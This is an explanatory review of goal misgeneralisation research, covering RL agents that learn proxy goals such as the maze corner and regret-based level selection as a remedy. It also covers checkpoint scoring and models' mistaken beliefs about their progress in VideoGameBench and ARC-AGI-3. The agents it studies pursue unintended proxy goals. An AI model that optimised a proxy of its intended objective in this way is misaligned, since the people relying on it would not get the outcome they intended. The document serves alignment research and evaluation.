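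Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other levels, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Training does not always find the best policy. If it can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, and α ≤ ε, it can stop at the one that pursues the proxy.

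For example, suppose 0.5% of the training levels have the cheese outside the corner and training stops within 0.01 of the best average. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average, which is within that limit. If every later level has the cheese outside the corner, and the same mouse loses more than 0.9 on each by ignoring it, its average loss rises to more than 0.9. The theorem proves that this outcome is possible, but does not establish how often training will produce it.

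### Choosing levels by regret

The proposed remedy is to choose levels by the agent's regret:

regret = best possible return in the level − the agent's return

The table shows the regret of a mouse that always goes to the corner and waits there. Reaching the cheese takes 20 steps where it is possible, and γ is 0.999.

| Level | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
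| Cheese elsewhere | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that looks for high regret will keep picking the second kind of level, however rare it was in the original mixture, until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Training for minimax regret means finding the policy whose highest regret on any level the program could pick is as low as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of this minimum also comes within ε of the best return on any later mixture of those levels. A policy that ignores the cheese cannot meet this standard if doing so lowers its return by more than ε.

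Choosing levels by low return alone does not work, because the mouse also earns 0 when the cheese is walled off. When the researchers tried it in the cheese maze, for most training mixtures around 80% of the levels in the program's collection were unsolvable, compared with around 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in the kinds of levels they would normally have mastered.

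The guarantee assumes that the program can find the highest-regret levels, that the agent can see everything relevant about the level, and that the reward is correct even in rare cases. If important information is hidden from the agent, there may be no policy that does well on every level, and the guarantee weakens.

### Results in three games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three games set in 13-by-13 mazes. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, which was the proxy. The third usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, but distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers trained agents on mixtures containing from 0.001% to 10% distinguishing levels, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

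The experiments compared ordinary random sampling with two programs that choose levels by regret. One, a form of prioritised level replay, samples levels from the same mixture, stores the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on those. The other, ACCEL, also edits the stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. In the main tests, these edits could make more copies of a distinguishing level but not turn an ordinary level into one.

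With random sampling, agents pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training in the corner and key games, or about 1% in the dish game. The agents that pursued the proxy still did well in ordinary levels and reached the proxy in distinguishing ones, so they had not lost their skills. In the corner game, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal when distinguishing levels made up 1% of training.

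ACCEL with exact regret values learned the right goal in all three games at every share above zero. At a share of 0.001%, a run of 200 million steps would sample roughly 1.6 million new levels, and only about 16 would have the cheese out of the corner. By storing and copying such levels, ACCEL can give the agent far more practice on them than random sampling would.

These results also show that the 2% from CoinRun is not a general threshold, since 2% would have been too little for random sampling in the corner game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2% as preventing the failure in CoinRun, which is a stronger claim than the original finding of a large improvement.

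The proxy's prominence also affects the threshold. The agent in the dish game received a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. The stack contained six copies of the dish's grid and one of the cheese's. With only one copy of each, even random sampling was fairly reliable at small shares. Extra copies of the dish's grid made random sampling much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

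Longer training helped random sampling slightly. At a share of 0.1% in the dish game, the agent gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. At lower shares, random sampling with 1.5 billion steps still did worse than most of the regret-based methods with 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run for the same number of training steps, roughly 80 minutes instead of 40 in the two cheese games.

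### Where choosing by regret still failed

The exact regret values came from a program that solved every maze, and solving every level is rarely possible in a larger game. The practical alternative replaces the best possible return with the highest return the agent has earned in each level. In the key game, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling.

For example, suppose the best possible return in a level with spare keys is 2.8, but the agent has never earned more than 1.0 and now averages 0.9. The true regret is 1.9, but the estimate is 0.1. An ordinary level where the agent once earned 2.8 and now averages 2.3 gets an estimate of 0.5. The program therefore keeps the ordinary level and drops the one that could have corrected the agent. This mistake is likely in the key game because chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent rarely gets a high return there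 by chance.

Both programs also became less reliable as distinguishing levels became rarer, and neither could use a level it never encountered. Allowing ACCEL to move the cheese, or change the numbers of keys and chests, solved the problem even when the original mixture had no distinguishing levels. The designer then doesn't need to know which proxy the agent has learned, but must let the program vary the right feature. Maps of the trained agents' performance in one maze also showed that an agent could fail only when the cheese was in certain squares.

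If no levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one are available before the agent is deployed, a different approach is needed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a 2024 proposal in which the agent detects an unfamiliar situation and asks an expert what to do, incurring a penalty for asking.

### Whether these agents have goals

Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals could also explain the CoinRun agent's behaviour, such as reaching the tall wall at the end. To check, they made the wall permeable. The agent reached it in 114 episodes, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

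Their networks also had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. In a comparison of 950 images, the estimate did not clearly change when a coin was present. The critic had therefore learned to predict high reward near the wall, while the part that chooses actions had learned to move right. Moving right may be closer to a habit than a goal, since the agent did not try to stop anywhere.

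A network can use an object as a landmark without treating it as the goal, so finding that a network detects the coin would not show that the coin is its goal. *Understanding RL Vision* found features inside a CoinRun network that detect various objects in the game, then traced how they affected the network's value estimates and actions. When Langosco and colleagues mapped which pixels affected their own critic, the wall mattered at least as much as the coin, but they could not rule out some role for the coin.

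*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the cheese-maze agents in more detail. This agent had trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner.

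Three distances predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the junction to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese. Always guessing the cheese was 71.4% accurate. The straight-line distance helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that the agent responded to cheese that looked close, even if walls made the route long.

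Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of internal values) tracked the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Changing one of the 32,768 internal values often sent the agent to a location the researchers chose.

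This is good evidence that the network represents the cheese's location and uses it to choose moves. But the edits gave only partial control over the agent. They worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location. Both the cheese and the corner attracted the agent, and the layout of the maze affected which one it chose, so "the wrong goal" is too simple a description. The agent could easily look reliable if it were tested on only a few mazes with the cheese nearby.

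### Goals left over from earlier training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), a larger study, offers another way to test whether such behaviour is consistent. Brown and Young trained agents to find one object in a small maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on a second object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never trained on, for 100 episodes per pair.

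The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and used these scores to predict the agent's choices, with the same formula that reward networks use to predict people's choices between clips. For 108 agents, scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore mostly consistent, although nothing in training had required them to be. This consistency does not show that the agents represent goals internally, because a set of simple habits could also produce a consistent ranking.

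Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, whereas the agent trained on a yellow line had preferred the yellow gem. Both studies used the same general type of image-processing network. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent will always favour one feature over the other.

Agents that trained on two objects in turn often kept some preference for the first. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value depends on the values of its colour and shape. In a simplified version, the two values add up, and training raises both equally until the rewarded object reaches a fixed total, say 4:

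| Stage | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of red cross | Value of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After further training on a red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Because the agent already values red when the second stage begins, it learns less about rings than it would have from scratch. Nothing in the second stage lowers the value of crosses. If the agent then has to choose between the red cross and the red ring, the model predicts that it will pick the cross about 73% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded only the ring.

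The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature to affect the value of another. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the alternatives tested did. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents. The study used one learning algorithm, one type of network and one run for each training sequence.

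Brown and Young did not test checkpoints, but their results suggest a risk for designers who train an agent to reach a checkpoint first and the finish later. Even if the second reward is correct, the agent may head for the checkpoint in levels where it is not on the way to the finish. Including some of those levels in the second stage could help the agent learn to ignore it.

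## Checkpoint scores for language models that play games

Researchers often test language models on games without training them on those games, and use checkpoints only to measure how far the models get. A badly chosen checkpoint can then mislead people about a model's progress, though it can't teach the model the wrong behaviour. The model can also misjudge its own progress, because it receives no reward for completing a step and has to tell from the screen whether it has done so.

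### From a walkthrough video to a score

*VideoGameBench* tests vision-language models on ten games from the 1990s, three of which its makers keep secret. A model receives the raw screen, the controls and a general objective. The scoring has four steps:

1. The researchers take checkpoint frames from a YouTube video of a person completing the game, and note when each frame appears. They choose screens that every player has to reach and that look the same each time, such as the one after a win against a gym leader in Pokémon.
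2. A program turns each frame into a perceptual hash, a short string of bits that changes little when the image changes little.
3. The program hashes every frame of the model's game and counts the bits that differ from each checkpoint's hash. This count is the Hamming distance, and by default a distance below 12 is a match.
4. The score is the time at which the furthest matched checkpoint appears in the video, as a percentage of the video's length.

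A simple perceptual hash shrinks the image to an 8-by-8 grid and records a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for the rest. A distance below 12 between two of these 64-bit hashes means that at least 53 bits match. Two unrelated images would differ in about 32 bits.

In the platform game Kirby's Dream Land, the first checkpoint is a star that carries the player onwards. It appears about 55 seconds into a 19-minute video, so reaching it scores 4.8% for that game and 0.48% for the ten-game benchmark. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both earned that 0.48%, the highest overall score, by reaching this one star. The paper says that a game's checkpoints all count equally, which would make the star worth 12.5% of the game's score, but the published scores are based on the star's time in the video.

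### Errors in matching and in the scale

In the puzzle game The Incredible Machine, a tiny picture of a textbook shows that the player has solved a level. The game window is 640 by 400 pixels, so each square of an 8-by-8 grid covers 80 by 50 pixels. A picture that fits inside one square would change about one bit, so the solved and unsolved screens would count as the same. *VideoGameBench* describes a plan to compare only a chosen part of the screen, which is the cropping remedy from the section on goal images.

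The program can also miss a checkpoint that the model has reached, because Kirby's health bar may differ from the one in the video or the video may have a different resolution. The researchers therefore tune the threshold by hand for some checkpoints. For Kirby they chose stricter values, between 6 and 8, which make a miss more likely when the health bar differs.

A false match late in a game would inflate a score the most, because only the furthest checkpoint counts. If the program wrongly matched some screen in Pokémon Crystal to the defeat of the eighth gym leader, the model would score 58%. The published results can't contain this kind of error, since no model scored above 4.8% in any game.

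Even with perfect matching, time in a video is a rough measure of progress. The first level of the shooting game Doom II ends about two minutes into its video, but a co-author with no experience of games finished it in under 20 seconds. The scale can also conflict with the instructions. The prompt for Pokémon Crystal gives becoming Champion as the ultimate goal, but a model that did so would score only 67%, because the remaining third is for beating eight more gym leaders and a trainer called Red.

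### What a score of zero can hide

A model scores zero until it reaches the first checkpoint, which comes early in some games and late in others. The first checkpoint in The Need for Speed requires winning a race and comes 12.5% of the way through the video. Civilization has only one checkpoint, for winning the whole game. In The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening, Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both stopped about 15 seconds of video short of the first checkpoint and scored 0%.

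The researchers therefore also estimated progress by hand, matching the furthest place each model had reached to a point in the video. They did this only for the seven public games, so the published averages cover different sets of games. The middle column below shows the automatic score recalculated for those seven.

| Model | Automatic, ten games | Automatic, seven public games | By hand, seven public games |
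|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.48% | 0.69% | 1.07% |
| GPT-4o | 0.09% | 0.13% | 1.05% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48% | 0.69% | 1.00% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 0% | 0% | 0.69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0.67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0.67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0% | 0% | 0.49% |

Much of the apparent gap between 0.48% and about 1% comes from the three secret games, in which every model scored zero. The hand estimates matter more for comparing models, because GPT-4o is far behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on the automatic score but slightly ahead by hand. That lead depends on Civilization, where the paper calls the estimates very noisy. Without that game, GPT-4o averages 0.90% and Gemini 1.14%.

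Luck also affects the scores, because each model played each game once. When the researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on Kirby five more times, it reached the star in four of them. An unlucky run would have reduced its benchmark score from 0.48% to zero. Slow responses also limited some models. GPT-4o missed the star in normal play but reached it in a version that pauses the game until the model responds.

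All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Their successors appear to have no published *VideoGameBench* scores, but they have done much better in similar games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed using only what was on the screen. The near-zero scores are therefore a poor guide to what models could do by mid-2026.

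### Models that misjudge what they have done

*VideoGameBench* also describes a model that was wrong about its own progress. At the start of Link's Awakening, the player can't leave the house until they talk to a man inside and get a shield. GPT-4o walked up to him and pressed the talk button repeatedly, but no dialogue appeared. At step 309 it wrote that it saw no sign of the shield and must confirm it had one before leaving. Later it tried to leave anyway, falsely believing it had spoken to him. The paper traces this belief to an earlier frame in which the two characters stood side by side.

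Standing next to the man is necessary but not sufficient for the conversation, just as holding the key is in the two-room game. GPT-4o chose the right target and a sensible test for reaching it, but acted as if a weaker test were enough. The error affected only this game because the model learned nothing permanent from it.

The first checkpoint is a sword on the beach outside, so any model that stays in the house scores zero. The score can't show whether the model stayed because of a mistaken belief about the conversation or for another reason. Llama 4 Maverick got stuck in the same house because it kept pressing "down" without lining its character up with the door, even though it had noted that the door was to the lower left. Only its written reasoning distinguishes this from a mistaken belief about the conversation.

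A model can also treat a finished task as unfinished. In Doom II, Gemini 2.0 Flash mistook a dead enemy for a living one and fired at it until the ammunition ran out.

The paper's Pokémon example is similar. In Pokémon Crystal, GPT-4o collected its first Pokémon and passed the first checkpoint, the only model to do so. It then replaced its notes with a plan for leaving the building, and forgot both that it had a Pokémon and that it was supposed to run an errand. Its score stayed at 0.9% because forgetting a checkpoint does not cancel it. The prompt may have added to the confusion, because it described the opening of Pokémon Red, which starts in Pallet Town with a choice of Bulbasaur, Charmander or Squirtle. Crystal has a different starting town and different first Pokémon.

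Better tools and notes can make a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach the first checkpoint in Crystal, but it completed the similar Pokémon Blue in a public livestream, where it had pathfinding tools, a memory system and hints about the game. The developer changed this set-up several times during the run and sometimes gave direct instructions, so the win doesn't show what the model could have done alone. Viewers marked its progress by hand. OpenAI's post on GPT-5.6 Sol reports the win in FireRed but doesn't describe any mistaken beliefs during the run.

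### Games that do not state the goal

Unlike these games, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, does not tell the model what it must do to win. It consists of 135 original puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, without words, numbers or familiar symbols. The model learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. A level ends when the player reaches its winning condition, which the paper also calls the terminal frame, but the player never sees that frame in advance.

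The model's input identifies the current level, which shows when the model has completed a level but not why. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) explains that an attempt at a level ends in completion or in a "game over" state. The player can restart the level at any time, but the restart counts as an action.

The makers designed the games so that random play would solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, with exceptions for easy opening levels, one of which random play solves once in 355 attempts. Smarter search did better in a 2025 competition on early versions of the games. The winning entry, StochasticGoose, trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen. Changing the screen is a simple proxy for doing something useful, and the program explored widely so that it might win by chance.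 It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

The score for a completed level compares the model's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

The baseline is roughly the median among first-time human players who completed the level. The paper's printed formula also squares the 1.15, which would allow 132%, but its text gives the limit as 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a system for playing these games, also gives 115%.

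An unfinished level scores zero. Levels are weighted 1, 2, 3 and so on, so later ones count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The official tests stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The table shows the results for a game with five levels.

| Levels completed | At the human pace | With twice as many actions | With five times as many |
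|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| First three | 40% | 10% | 1.6% |
| All five | 100% | 25% | 4% |

A model can score low despite completing some levels, as in *VideoGameBench*. A model that slowly finished the first level of every game and nothing else would average about 0.3%, within the 0.10% to 0.50% range of the leading models' scores at the benchmark's release.

The claim that humans can solve all the games means only that, for each game, at least two of the ten or so people who tried it completed every level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games.

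### Results during 2026

Scores rose quickly within six months. The table gives results on the semi-private set, 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The first three figures come from ARC Prize and OpenAI, the Claude Opus 5 figure from The Decoder, and the GPT-6 Astra figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
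|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A harness is the program that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the two harnesses in the table. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

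OpenAI had argued in July that this difference matters. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again on each move from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the model also lost the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use a single set-up without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

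For GPT-6 Astra, the harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. It scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none", and 62.7% in the Standard harness with reasoning set to maximum. A player that has to discover the goal does much worse if it can't retain what it learns. But memory doesn't explain all of the progress, since the best score in the Standard harness also rose from 0.50% to 62.7%.

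TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

### Wrong ideas of how to win

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and the models' written reasoning. The analysts wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

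Most often, a model identified what an action did but not its purpose. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. By step 4, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified an action that turned the container, and by step 6, one that applied paint. It never combined the two into a plan to copy the pattern, and it scored 0%.

In another game, Opus discovered the right way to rotate and place a shape at step 23, but then wrongly tried to make whole shapes overlap. It also treated changes in the top row of the screen as progress. Opus was in effect using its own checkpoint, which was unrelated to winning, and it scored 0% in this game too.

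The models took some wrong goals from other games. They explained unfamiliar puzzles as versions of Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and then used actions to test rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks.

Winning a level could reinforce a wrong idea about how a game works. In the game ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this error. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus concluded that it should click on each target to fill it. It never recovered and scored 2.04% on the game.

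In the first level of ka59, as in the CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the end, the right idea and the wrong one both led to a win. CoinRun agents formed their habits over millions of training steps, whereas Opus formed its theory during a single game and could in principle have dropped it when the second level contradicted it. ARC Prize suggests that models need an explicit check on why they won a level before they use that explanation in later levels.

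The analysis doesn't show how often each kind of error occurred. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a special mode that encouraged it to explain itself, so it may have reasoned differently in the scored runs. Both models scored below 0.5% on the semi-private set, and their errors may not be typical of later models. ARC Prize's article on GPT-6 Astra covers its notes, tools and efficiency, but describes no wrongly inferred goals. In the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It is unlikely to have done that by meeting the winning conditions by chance, although it could still have won some easier levels while misunderstanding the game, as happened in ka59.
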